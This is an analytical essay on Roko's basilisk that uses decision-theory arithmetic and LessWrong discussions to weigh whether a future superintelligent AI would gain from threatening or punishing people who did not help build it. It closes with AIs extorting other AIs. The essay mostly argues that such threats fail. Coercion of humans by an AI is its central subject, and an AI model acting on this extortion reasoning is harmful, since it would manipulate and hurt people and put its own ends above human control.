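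Jiro's description of the benefit includes the missing condition. A commitment helps you in some worlds "because others know you are a X-doing kind of guy". The same condition appears in Jiro's comparison with terrorists, whose ideology drives them to pointless violence. The ideology sometimes hurts them, but at other times it helps them because people know they hold it. If nobody knew, it would only hurt them.

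People might be able to infer the commitment from the fact that the AI would gain by making it. TobyBartels made this kind of argument about an AI that rewards its helpers. If we have good reason to think that the AI will reward us, we will help it, so the AI benefits if we have such a reason. We can't have one unless the AI actually rewards people, so it will.

The argument is consistent, but so is the opposite one. If we have good reason to think that the AI won't reward or punish anyone, we won't help, and it will have no reason to do either. These are like two equilibria of a program game, and the argument does not show that the AI and the people deciding whether to help it will reach the one in which people help. It also assumes that what we have good reason to believe depends on what the AI will do, which is the point in dispute.

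Bogus asked why an AI that could influence the past would threaten people when it could reward its creators instead. Jiro expected a mixture of rewards and punishments to work best. Rewards and punishments could require very different amounts of resources, because the AI has to reward people when its promise works and punish them when its threat fails. Suppose one person in a hundred helps, and each reward or punishment uses 10 units of resources. Rewarding the helpers would use an average of 0.1 units per person, while punishing everyone else would use 9.9.

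Rewards may also appeal to people more. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another LessWrong post, thought that nobody had invested in AI out of fear of the basilisk. But the commenter had met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for work that made its creation more likely. An AI that already exists has no more reason to keep an undetected promise than to carry out an undetected threat, though breaking the promise would save it much less than dropping the threat.

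### Whether a rough idea of the AI is enough

Alice has read Bob's code, but nobody can read the code of an AI that does not exist. LessWrong users have argued about whether a person would need to know nearly as much about the AI as Alice knows about Bob for the threat to work. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* says that acausal extortion, in which the threat does not influence the victim through ordinary cause and effect, doesn't work on humans.

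In a forum discussion of the question, one user said that people cannot model a superintelligence well enough to tell whether it would carry out a threat or only pretend to. The user added that the AI would know this and keep its resources rather than spend them on carrying out the threat. The person who started the discussion worried that a detailed model might be unnecessary, since Yudkowsky seemed to think it could be rational to cooperate with a very alien AI in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

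That person developed the reply in a later post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. The post argues that most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it would punish someone, so a person needs to understand only the reasoning behind that decision. That reasoning may be simple enough to write in a few sentences.

We can use the signal formula to see how little a person might need to know. Suppose that in a proportion c of cases a person's forecast depends on what the AI would actually do and is correct, and that in all other cases it is no better than a coin toss. Then r − f is simply c. If 30 per cent of people again help when they expect punishment and 10 per cent when they don't,

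p − q = 0.2c.

With B at 100 and k at 10, the AI gains from punishing only if c is above 38 per cent. But punishing people might take a superintelligent AI very little effort, so k could be much lower. The threshold for c falls to about 4 per cent if k is 1 and about 0.04 per cent if k is 0.01.

So the later post may be right that a rough idea could be enough. It also suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing people only in some randomly chosen worlds, like Schelling's threats that are carried out with a probability below one. But if c is zero, the AI loses something and gains nothing by punishing, even if it punishes at random or punishment takes few resources. The value of c could also be negative. If people are most frightened in exactly the worlds where they go on to build a harmless AI, AIs that punish will have received less help than AIs that don't.

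A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* proposed testing the reasoning by writing a program that convinces itself it is being blackmailed and then checking each step. If we describe Alice as a program, Bob's code is one of her inputs, and changing his code can change what she does. A person living today has no such input. At most she has a list of AIs that people might build and an estimate of how likely each is. Her program gives the same answer whichever of these AIs people eventually build, so p equals q.

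The later post tries to avoid this problem by having the person and the AI go through the same short argument. If the conclusion is that the AI should punish, the person expects punishment and the AI inflicts it. The post considers an AI that goes through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the conclusion. It replies that the argument then never described what the AI would do, so the person was wrong to find it convincing.

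This reply seems to help Yudkowsky's side more. The argument has a further step, also simple enough for a person to understand, which is that people can't distinguish an AI that acts on the conclusion from one that ignores it. An AI that takes this step will not punish, and a person who takes it will not expect punishment. Someone who stops before this step may be frightened, but what the AI does won't change how frightened they are.

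The comparison with cooperation also has a weakness. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain if they can predict each other well enough to cooperate, so each has a reason to study the other and to be easy to predict. A person who studies a blackmailer closely enough to give it a reason to punish her only makes herself worse off, and Yudkowsky asked why anyone would do that.

Even a perfect forecast would not affect someone who did not mind the punishment. The AI may come into existence long after she has died, and could then punish only a copy of her. If she does not care what happens to the copy, expecting punishment makes her no more likely to help, and again p equals q. The commenter who proposed writing a program also questioned whether it could be rational to punish a copy because the original person had once imagined that the AI might exist.

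### The possibility of being in a simulation

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* gives a different reason for people to take the threat personally. If a computer can simulate a mind, a person thinking about the basilisk might already be one of the AI's simulations. The post compares two hypotheses. On the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in ten thousand asks whether to help create simulations of people asking the same question, who will suffer if they answer no. On the second, people who answered yes have filled the universe with such simulations, so nearly everyone in it is asking the question. The probability of asking it is then

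0.0001 if the world is as it appears

about 1 if simulations fill the universe.

Asking the question therefore favours the second hypothesis by a factor of ten thousand. The conclusion still depends on how likely that hypothesis was to begin with. An initial probability of one in a million would rise to only about 1 per cent. The post also concedes that the same reasoning would support any hypothesis on which most observers have exactly our thoughts. In the comments, its author raises the possibility that the number of other people with similar thoughts is irrelevant, because each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is me.

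The AI has to compare how likely people are to help if it will punish those who don't with how likely they are to help if it won't. Both probabilities depend on what a person would be thinking in each case. Running simulations does not obviously change that. Someone inside a simulation who decides to help cannot bring the AI into existence, because it is already running the simulation. Only people outside could have helped to create it, and their decisions depended on how many simulations they expected. The AI can no longer change that expectation by running more.

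The post suggests a benefit the AI could get from punishing that doesn't depend on its influence over people. The AI might suspect that it is in a simulation and that a more powerful agent will punish it unless it punishes others. This benefit would be part of V, and if it were large enough, the AI could gain from punishing even when p equals q. But the AI would need some reason to think the more powerful agent wanted it to punish people. A commenter on the post thought an AI with such worries would be busy placating its own possible simulators and would probably not spend time on people who had died long ago.

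### When frightened people build what they fear

Punishing AIs might have received more help than other AIs even if nobody could predict what an AI would do. For example, people who are frightened of a punishing AI, like DanArmak's builders, may work hard to build one before anybody else does. Their fear then explains both why the AI received help and why it was designed to punish.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible histories, each ending with an AI. In 200 of them, people are frightened, half of those who could help create the AI do so, and the AI is usually a punishing one. In the other 800 histories, people are calm, one in ten of those who could help does so, and the AI is usually harmless.

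| | Histories with a punishing AI | Histories with a harmless AI | Chance that a person helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are frightened | 160 | 40 | 50% |
| People are calm | 40 | 760 | 10% |

Among the 200 punishing AIs, the average chance that a person helped is

p = (160 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.1) / 200 = 0.42.

Among the 800 harmless ones it is

q = (40 × 0.5 + 760 × 0.1) / 800 = 0.12.

If B is 100 and k is 10, a punishing AI gets an average of 42 − 5.8 = 36.2 per person, and a harmless one gets 12. The gap between p and q is 30 percentage points, and under the inequality, the AI seems to do better by punishing.

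But a harmless AI does better than a punishing one within each kind of history. It gets 50 rather than 45 where people were frightened, and 10 rather than 1 where they were calm. Punishing AIs do better overall only because they come more often from histories in which people were frightened enough to help.

If the builders have fixed what the AI will do, it has no decision to make. But if they have only given it an inclination to punish, it can still choose. An AI that reasons causally would see that its choice cannot change whether people were frightened or how many helped, so it would set p equal to q and decide not to punish.

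An evidential reasoner that did not know its own history might choose to punish, because punishing would be evidence that it came from a world where many people had helped out of fear. It would lose this reason once it learned what its world had been like. It must find out who refused before it can punish them, and the records that identify them would probably also show whether people had been frightened. So it would punish only if it had committed itself to punishing before looking at those records, which is the situation Jiro described. Even then, if it could already detect its inclination to punish, it might not treat the choice as further evidence. Defenders of evidential reasoning make the same argument about the smoking lesion problem.

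A policy reasoner asks what would have happened if its rule had been different. The answer depends on why people were frightened. Suppose a forum post frightened them in 200 of the 1,000 histories, and would have done so whatever the AI's rule was. Over all the histories, 18 per cent of people then help under either rule. The AI gains an average of 18 − 8.2 = 9.8 if its rule is to punish, and 18 if its rule is not to punish.

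Suppose that in 20 of the 200 frightened histories, people were frightened only because they had correctly worked out the AI's rule. Under a rule of not punishing, 17.2 per cent of people would help, so that rule is still much better. Even if all the fear had come from correct forecasts, not punishing would bring 10, slightly more than the 9.8 from punishing, because an AI that punished would still have to punish nine people in ten in the 800 calm histories.

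The policy reasoner might punish if it lost less by doing so. If k is 1 and correct forecasts cause all the fear, punishing would yield 17.2 and not punishing would yield 10. But if correct forecasts cause only a tenth of the fear, the two rules yield almost the same, with punishing very slightly worse. The AI needs to know how much of the fear depended on its own rule, and it cannot learn this from the overall correlation of 30 percentage points.

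### Rival AIs with opposite demands

Someone who fears one future AI could also imagine another with the opposite demand. In the 2014 discussion, AmagicalFishy asked why people should worry more about Roko's AI than about one that gave eternal bliss to everybody who had not helped to create it. RowanE replied that humans will build any future AI, so we know something about what it might want. That leaves plenty of uncertainty, but not enough to assume that every possible AI has an equally likely opposite.

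RowanE may be right that the demands do not cancel out exactly, but they don't have to. Suppose one AI will exist with probability α and punish people who did not help it, and another will exist with probability β and punish people who did help the first. If helping costs a person 30 and each punishment costs her 60, she should help only if

60(α − β) > 30,

which means the first AI has to be more likely than its rival by over 50 percentage points.

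The worse the punishment, the smaller the difference between α and β needed to make her help. If she would lose 3 million, a difference of one in 100,000 would be enough. This is why people compare Roko's argument with Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of an infinite reward or punishment outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* rejects the comparison because people might build a superintelligent AI on this planet within decades. It adds that once someone is suffering enough, nothing matters more to her than making it stop. The commenter who proposed writing a program answered that extreme suffering still has to be likely enough to justify acting on it.

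Fear of extreme punishment makes a person more likely to help, but it doesn't give the AI more reason to punish her. She decides based on the punishment she imagines, and the AI cannot change what she imagined by punishing her more harshly later.

Interstice, a participant in the later forum discussion, argued that many possible AIs would compete to influence us, and that some would have an incentive to punish people for giving in to others. We therefore can't tell what a blackmailer would want us to do, which makes threatening us pointless. In the signal formula, rival AIs reduce how much expecting punishment raises a person's chance of helping. If she equally fears being punished for helping and for not helping, neither AI gains from its threat.

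The later post replies that AIs able to compete in this way should also be able to cooperate, since decision theories like Yudkowsky's were developed partly to solve coordination problems. The AIs might all agree to punish people who had not helped to create some kind of superintelligent AI, or they might agree to forbid extortion. The post treats the second outcome as a serious possibility but suggests that such an agreement probably would not protect humans, because humans exclude animals from their own agreements.

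People today would have to know about any agreement the AIs made before it could influence them. If they guess that there will be a joint threat, they will make the same guess whether or not the AIs ever agree to carry it out.

AIs might be better able to make such threats against each other than against humans. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that extortion between future AIs and humans probably doesn't work, but worried that the same argument would no longer apply once AI had been developed. An AI that is already running might be able to predict a later AI's design in far more detail than any human could, perhaps because it is helping to write the code. The earlier AI would then be in Alice's position, and a threat from a program that nobody had yet run could affect what it did.
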